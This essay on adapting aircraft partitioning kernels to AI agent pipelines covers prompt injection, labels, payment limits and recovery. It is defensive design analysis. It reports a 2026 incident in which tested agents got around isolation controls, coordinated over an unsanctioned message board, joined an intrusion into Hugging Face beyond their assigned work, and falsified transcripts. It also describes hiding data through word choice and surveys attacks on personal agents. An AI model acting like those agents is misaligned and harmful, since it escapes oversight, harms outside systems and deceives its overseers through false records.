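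Another approach is to have the agent write its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of data tracking in AI agents, a system called CaMeL separates the steps an agent will take from the data it uses. A stranger can then affect the data but can't add a step. *Twin Agent* (2026) observes that planning first is less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to change its approach based on results. A fixed plan could work for paying a routine invoice but not for responding to a cracked boiler.

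Finally, somebody has to supply the labels and policies. *APPA* makes this easier by accepting unlabelled tools and recording them as unresolved sources. An action that passes *APPA*'s checks with partial labels would also pass with full ones, so a company can safely add labels gradually.

### A message with an expiry time

Types and labels don't tell the planner whether a report is accurate or still up to date. Kopetz's oil-temperature reading comes with information of this kind, its expiry time. He calls the interface that carries it a temporal firewall. The calculation is

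time valid = (accuracy needed − sensor error) ÷ fastest possible change

With Rushby's figures, this gives 0.5% ÷ 1% per second, or 500 milliseconds. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.1%, the reading would be valid for 400 milliseconds. The receiver needs only a clock to apply the limit, and the limit is right for every reading if the assumptions about the sensor and the oil are correct.

An AI service could attach something similar to some of its claims, but rarely a guarantee this strong.

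| Claim in the reader's report | What the reader can truthfully attach | When the claim might stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice asks for $4,800 | The file, the place on the page and the time of reading | Never for this file, although the firm may send a corrected invoice |
| The heating will be off for two weeks | Who said so, and when | As soon as the repair goes better or worse than expected |
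| The firm uses this bank account | The company record that it matches | At any moment |
| The firm worked forty hours | That the firm says so | The reader can't tell whether it was ever true |

A reading of oil temperature has an expiry time because physics limits how quickly the temperature can change, whereas a firm can change its bank account at any moment. The company could still set an expiry time by policy, such as by confirming accounts by telephone every 90 days, but the interval would reflect how much risk it accepts, since an account could change before the 90 days are up.

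The most useful label to attach to a claim may be its source. "The firm says it worked forty hours" is true even if the firm is lying, and it lets the planner see that somebody still has to confirm the hours.

The reader could also attach a probability. If the company limits it to four digits, it has no room for a hidden instruction, and the planner can use it to decide when to ask an employee. If a wrong payment loses the full amount, and a review costs $20, the planner should pay without a review only if

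(1 − probability of being right) × amount < $20

The reader would have to be more than 90% likely to be right for a $200 invoice, and more than 99.58% likely for a $4,800 one.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that claims the reader gives a 90% chance are right about 90% of the time. The evidence on language models is mixed. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less so afterwards. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions they had built, and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence, although larger models did so less. Both results are old by the standards of the field, and neither involved invoices, so a company would have to measure its own reader's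 calibration.

The company could do this by grouping past reports by stated probability and having employees check a sample from each group. In 1,000 reports, a reader that is right 99.6% of the time would make about 4 mistakes and one that is right 99% of the time would make about 10, so employees would have to check many reports to tell them apart. The company would need that precision to pay $4,800 invoices without a review.

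Calibration is also a weaker property than Kopetz's expiry time, because it describes the average over many claims. A reader that was perfectly calibrated on last year's invoices can still misread a new supplier's layout every time and report high confidence. An attacker would look for such a layout. The stated probability comes from the same model that produced the amount, so whatever causes the reader to output $48,000 may also cause it to assign that figure a high probability.

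## What a partitioning kernel for AI services would have to guarantee

The company now has several partial defences that rely on one another, including sandboxes, short forms, labels and a checker. For example, a payment limit does little if the planner can reach the bank by another route, and labels are of little use if the reader can remove them. Somebody therefore has to state what the defences must guarantee together, and which part enforces each guarantee.

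### Three demands from 1972

In 1972, James Anderson described a mechanism called a reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. It stands between programs and the things they want to use, and allows or refuses each attempt. It has to meet three demands:

- Every attempt goes through it.
- No program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A partitioning kernel is a reference monitor for memory, processor time, devices and messages. A language model can't contain its own monitor, as Zou and colleagues explain in their proposal for AgentKernel, an operating system for AI agents. If the security check is an instruction in the model's context window, injected text that changes the model's behaviour can also change how it applies the check.

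Requiring the kernel to be small rules out even more. The proofs for seL4 took years even though the kernel is small, and nobody can analyse the billions of weights in a language model that way. A kernel therefore can't enforce anything that depends on the meaning of a sentence, although it can make sure that some other component always examines the sentence. The practical test for each of the eight guarantees below is whether a small, fixed program could enforce it without understanding the messages.

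### Services communicate only through declared channels

An aircraft's kernel already provides this guarantee through its list of declared ports and channels, and it doesn't have to read the messages.

Shared services make the list of channels harder to write. Suppose the company gives the reader, the planner and the payer one file store, which each may read and write. The reader can leave a file there for the payer, although the company declared no channel between them. A kernel wouldn't stop this, because the policy lets the reader influence the file store and the file store influence the payer. Intransitive noninterference still holds, as it did when C copied the fuel figure from A to B. The company has to examine every route that the listed channels form, not just each channel. It could close this route by giving each service a separate store.

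### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board on a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 1,200 agents there are about 1.4 million possible pairs of sender and receiver,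 none of which should have been on the list of declared channels.

The agents needed only ordinary permissions to use the board, and METR's understanding is that the shared service wasn't designed to keep different users' activity apart. The company's file store is similar. A perfect kernel might have allowed the board too, if its policy let every agent read from and write to that service.

A failure of resource isolation had let the agents recruit one another, and once the channel existed, the content of the messages mattered. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. Together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned work.

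The channel problem also predated the attack. Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the investigation, notes that by OpenAI's account agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans for tighter network access, confined execution and more monitoring, and claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident. Detection would have helped, but the kernel's guarantee requires prevention.

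OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That is fair, since better-behaved agents wouldn't have used the board this way. But a kernel has to keep its guarantee even when programs misbehave, so the seL4 proof assumes they are malicious.

### Nothing persists between jobs except declared memory

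When the planner finishes with the boiler firm's invoice and starts on the painters', nothing from the first job should affect the second unless the company chose to keep it. This is noninterference between one job and the next. Let h and h′ be two histories of earlier jobs that leave the same declared memory. For any new job j, with the same random choices,

output(h, j) = output(h′, j)

The aircraft counterpart is Rushby's programs that restart from a known point on every turn. A kernel can enforce the rule by starting each job with an empty context window and a new sandbox, then copying in only the declared memory. It can do this without interpreting the data it deletes. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends a fresh sandbox for each session because one kept after its user has finished can contaminate the next user's work. His paper presents a design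 for running agents on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines.

Model weights are an easily overlooked form of memory. If the company fine-tunes the planner on last year's reports, the weights become a memory of those reports, and the company should declare them as memory. Declared memory can also store mistakes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that condense their notes when the context window fills up, which can turn a tool's error or an attacker's sentence into a lasting note. A kernel can control which file holds the note but can't determine whether the note is true.

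### A message cannot choose the receiver's instructions or tools

Engineers set the code and configuration of an aircraft's programs before flight, and incoming data can't change them. A kernel for AI services could likewise store the planner's instructions and tool list where no message can alter them.

In *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must provide a manifest before it starts, listing the files, websites, tools and outputs it needs. The system then builds an environment with interfaces for only those items. If the manifest doesn't include network access, an agent that receives a hidden instruction to contact a website has no interface for doing so.

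Several people may set limits on the same agent. Zou and colleagues allow only the actions on which all the limits agree:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The three sets are the actions that the developer, the operator and the current context each permit. Suppose the developer lets the planner search records, message employees and order payments, but the context rule for unfamiliar suppliers permits only searches and messages. The planner can't order a payment to an unfamiliar supplier, even if the operator's list allows it. An agent that starts a helper can give the helper only permissions that the agent itself has.

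The list also has to identify the exact program behind each tool. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious add-on may replace a trusted tool with another program of the same name.

Even with all this, the planner can still choose among its permitted tools, and an email can influence that choice. If the planner is allowed to message employees, an instruction hidden in the email might make it send them a false warning. Only the planner can prevent this, by fixing its plan before it reads the email or by accepting only a short form.

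### Origin labels survive copying and summarising

In an aircraft, a sensor reading may carry a status code or an expiry time, and the receiver rarely rewords the reading, whereas AI services constantly summarise what they receive.

A small program can enforce FIDES's rule for combining labels, but the resulting labels are often too strict. Suppose the planner writes its notes from a payment rule (trusted and public), an employee's salary (trusted and secret) and a supplier's email (untrusted and public). Every sentence in the notes is then labeled untrusted and secret, including the one that states the payment rule.

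Zou and colleagues propose labelling each remembered item separately. The system divides the conversation by source, extracts the items worth remembering, works out which sources support each item, and applies only those sources' labels. The payment rule stays trusted and public. But the kernel can't enforce these labels by itself, as it can coarser ones, because some component has to read the text to work out which source supports which item. Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker could write text that makes the sources hard to tell apart and so get a label that is too lenient.

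### Untrusted content has a bounded effect on consequential actions

Aircraft engineers limit how far and how fast an autopilot can move the controls, so that pilots have time to recover from a fault. The company's equivalent is a limit on payments. Ordinary software in front of the payer can enforce it because comparing an amount with a limit doesn't require understanding the invoice.

The company needs a monthly limit on total payments as well as a limit on each payment. Otherwise, 200 malicious emails that each obtain $5,000 would cost it $1 million without any payment exceeding the limit. Other sequences of permitted actions can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that leaks internal data by reading it, summarising it, writing a document and uploading it, even though each step may be legitimate.

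Podala Narasimha uses a rule that Meta calls the "Agents Rule of Two" to decide where limits are most necessary. An agent can usually do serious harm only if it is exposed to untrusted input, has access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and can change something or communicate outside. The reader meets only the first condition, and the payer never sees a supplier's email. The planner meets all three because it works from strangers' claims, has the company's records and can order payments, so its orders need the tightest limits.

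Podala Narasimha also enforces the limit where the action takes effect. In his design, the software that controls a group of machines refuses an agent's request to shut down every copy of a program, even if the agent has stolen a password and bypassed the usual checkpoint. The company could similarly ask its bank to apply the monthly total.

A payment limit can't protect the painters' advance, so the company would also need a schedule that pays it automatically unless an employee intervenes.

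### Something that fails independently checks consequential content

Some airliners use flight-control computers with different processors and separately written software, so that one design mistake is less likely to disable them all. For the company, the equivalent is having something other than the reader's model check the amount against the invoice.

The kernel can make the check unavoidable by letting the planner write to the checker and the checker write to the payer, while blocking writes from the planner to the payer. The encryption controller similarly has no direct path from RED to BLACK. But the kernel can't stop the planner and the checker from making the same mistake, such as both misreading a coffee stain.

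AgentKernel includes language models that screen incoming text and judge whether an action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well these models resist attack. They argue that the screening layers look at different features of a message, but the layers could still fail on the same messages. An arithmetic check or an employee with the original invoice is more likely to fail independently of the models.

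### Someone can trace contaminated state and restore it

Suppose the planner stores a false bank account number on 1 March, and an employee notices it on 31 March, after 1,000 more jobs. An exact way to find the damage, suggested by noninterference, is to delete the false note from the record, run the later jobs again with the same random choices, and see which results change. Recording which jobs read which notes takes less computation. If 12 jobs read the false note and 3 others used their results, the company has 15 jobs to review instead of 1,000.

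A kernel can keep these records and saved copies of memory without interpreting their contents, much as aircraft systems record faults and restart from a known state. It can't detect that the account number is false, so that check has to happen outside the kernel.

The kernel must prevent services from altering the record of their actions. In the July incident, agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In AgentKernel, the kernel would sign its record of every action and compare that record with the agent's stated plan, which could expose actions the agent claimed but didn't take.

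Restoring an agent's memory doesn't reverse the payments it has made. Podala Narasimha therefore prefers that agents propose changes a person can review and reverse. A company could get some of the same protection by delaying payments to new accounts by a day.

### A safe reduced service remains when a component is cut off

When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots fly the aircraft. The company needs a similar fallback for when it has to shut down the reader. The kernel can switch to that fallback in response to simple signs, such as a missed deadline or too many actions in an hour. Podala Narasimha's design includes such circuit breakers, partly to stop an agent that keeps restarting the same program.

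The rest depends on the other services. The planner must be able to work without the reader, perhaps by paying standing agreements from a stored schedule while employees handle urgent invoices. If the reader normally processes a million emails a year, or about 2,700 a day, replacing it fully would take 27 employees who can each enter 100 a day. If the company no longer employs people who know the work, it has no safe reduced service, however good its kernel is.

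### Dividing the work

| Guarantee | Aircraft counterpart | Does enforcing it require understanding content? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared channels only | Declared ports and channels | No | Kernel |
| No undeclared memory between jobs | Restart from a known point | No | Kernel |
| Messages can't choose instructions or tools | Code and configuration fixed before flight | Not to fix the list, but yes to prevent misuse of a listed tool | Kernel and receiver |
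| Labels survive summaries | Status codes and expiry times | Not for coarse labels, but yes for fine ones | Kernel, with an outside checker for fine labels |
| Bounded effect on actions | Limits on the autopilot's authority | Not for amounts and accounts, but yes for effects nobody listed | Kernel and receiver |
| Independent check | Computers of different design | Usually | Outside checker, which the kernel makes unavoidable |
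| Tracing and restoring | Fault records and saved states | Not to keep records, but yes to recognise the mistake | Kernel and outside checker |
| Safe reduced service | Pilots or a simple backup controller | Not to switch on a simple sign, but yes to recognise subtler faults | Kernel and receiver |

### What the 2026 proposals have measured

Jing and colleagues give the most general definition of a broken boundary. They place boundaries between an agent and its user, its tools, its actions, other agents and the outside world. A contract at each boundary limits the trust, authority, capabilities and lasting memory that may pass through, and a transfer breaks isolation only if it exceeds those limits. If the planner obeys a hidden instruction in the reader's report, the report has gained authority that its contract didn't allow. A report that gives $48,000 instead of $4,800 doesn't break isolation,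 because the contract covers a message's status and not its accuracy.

The survey contains no new measurements. According to the survey, researchers have studied attacks through user messages and outside content fairly well, but have studied isolation between agents and recovery of lasting memory less systematically. It also calls for tests of whether labels survive summarising.

The AgentKernel and AgenticOS designs address most of the eight guarantees, but neither paper reports tests against attacks. Zou and colleagues leave AgentKernel's performance tests, security tests and machine-checked proofs to future work. They compare AgentKernel with six existing systems on 15 features, but took the features from their own design and assigned the ratings themselves.

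AgentKernel's security also depends on the assumption that agents can reach models, tools and storage only through its three interfaces. The July incident shows how much work it can take to make that assumption true. The designers concede that the part of the system everyone must trust is large, which conflicts with the requirement that it be small. They also treat a poor decision that breaks no policy as a reliability problem rather than a security problem, so the $48,000 payment may fall outside their guarantees.

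AgenticOS comes closer to meeting the demand for smallness by separating a tiny kernel from the larger layer that interprets agents' requests. Zhao and colleagues accept that no system can determine the true purpose of every program, and that an agent can still leak information through its choice among acceptable wordings. An agent with eight ways to phrase each of 20 sentences can hide 60 bits, enough for a random eight-character password.

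Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four open-source personal agents, including OpenClaw, which runs on a user's own computer and can install skills written by strangers. They reset each machine before every attack and monitored the operating system for the forbidden event rather than relying on the agent's reply. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and 7 each against IronClaw and Nanobot, although 4 of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw.

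| Guarantee | Attack | Agents it worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Declared channels only | Send unauthorised messages | 4 of 4 |
| No undeclared memory between jobs | Obtain another user's data | 4 of 4 |
| No undeclared memory between jobs | Have a skill tamper with the agent's memory | 3 of 3 where the attack applied |
| Messages can't choose instructions or tools | Inject an extra command into a tool call | 3 of 4 |
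| Tracing and restoring | Alter the log | 3 of 4 |

Conventional sandboxes did much better. All five attacks on files, settings and passwords outside the sandbox worked against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Only 2 of 15 such attacks worked against the other three agents. However, all four agents put trusted and untrusted data in the same context window, and none properly separated different users' sessions.

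These results show that popular agents lack protections that operating systems have had for decades, but not that AgentKernel or AgenticOS would supply those protections. The tests also didn't measure labels, limits on consequential actions, independent checks or reduced service, the guarantees that matter most when a permitted message contains a wrong amount.

### One failure in a billion hours

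Aviation regulators expect each kind of catastrophic system failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough budget. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, which gives

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

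They also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

In the earlier example, a company receives 200 malicious emails a year and one in a thousand works, so an attack succeeds once every five years on average. That is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 23,000 times aviation's limit. But that limit applies to catastrophes, and regulators allow less serious failures to happen more often. A firm cap on payments therefore matters here too, because it can keep a successful attack from becoming a catastrophe for the company.

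Testing alone can't establish such a low rate for an aircraft. Test hours accumulate faster for AI services because a developer can run many copies at once. To be 95% confident of a rate below one in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which a million copies could complete in 125 days. But the copies would have to meet the situations that arise in real work, and an attacker, unlike the weather an autopilot faces, chooses those situations to make the service fail.

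Current tests are much smaller. Pirch and colleagues tried each attack three times. An attack that failed all three times could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, unless the agent's structure makes the attack impossible.

Aircraft engineers rely on strict development methods and on designs in which no single fault can cause a catastrophe, rather than claiming to have measured a one-in-a-billion failure rate for software. The proofs for seL4 offer comparable or better evidence for part of what a kernel does, but the best available evidence for labels on summaries or checks on meaning is a success rate on a benchmark.

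### Whether so strict a kernel would still be useful

A manifest allows only what somebody planned for, which limits an AI service's ability to handle the unexpected events people use it for. For example, if the boiler cracks and a planner has no permission to postpone the painters, it will send them to a freezing building. Restricted types and labels have also made some agents much less useful in tests.

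Zhao and colleagues acknowledge further drawbacks. Existing software won't run unmodified in their agent environment, and each request may pass through several layers, which adds delay. Users may respond to inconvenience by granting everything an agent asks for. Pirch and colleagues note that phone users already do this with apps, and that malicious skills can exploit the habit. Strict separation can also create dangers, as it did when separate computers controlled an airliner's thrust and pitch.

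Zou and colleagues reply that strong limits let operators give agents more freedom, because an operator then only has to ask whether the agent can exceed the limit, which is easier than asking whether it will behave well. Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month and each review costs $20. If it doesn't trust the planner at all, it reviews every invoice for $20,000. If a reliable limit lets it review only the 50 largest, it spends $1,000. The argument is sound, but Zou and colleagues have no measurements to support it, and it works only for harms that somebody can express as a limit. It is easy to write a limit that caps payments at $5,000, but not one that lets an agent postpone the painters only for a good reason.

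A company can reduce the conflict by restricting what the services do more tightly than what they say to each other. The reader and the planner could exchange ordinary language in a compartment that has no way to move money or contact outsiders. Their conclusions could leave the compartment only as a short form or as a proposal to an employee. The planner could then suggest postponing the painters because of a cracked boiler, even though no manifest covered that case, and an employee could approve the change in a minute.

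This works less well when nearly every step is an action. An agent repairing a company's computers may have to restart a program to find out what is wrong with it, and an employee who approves each restart may as well do the repair.
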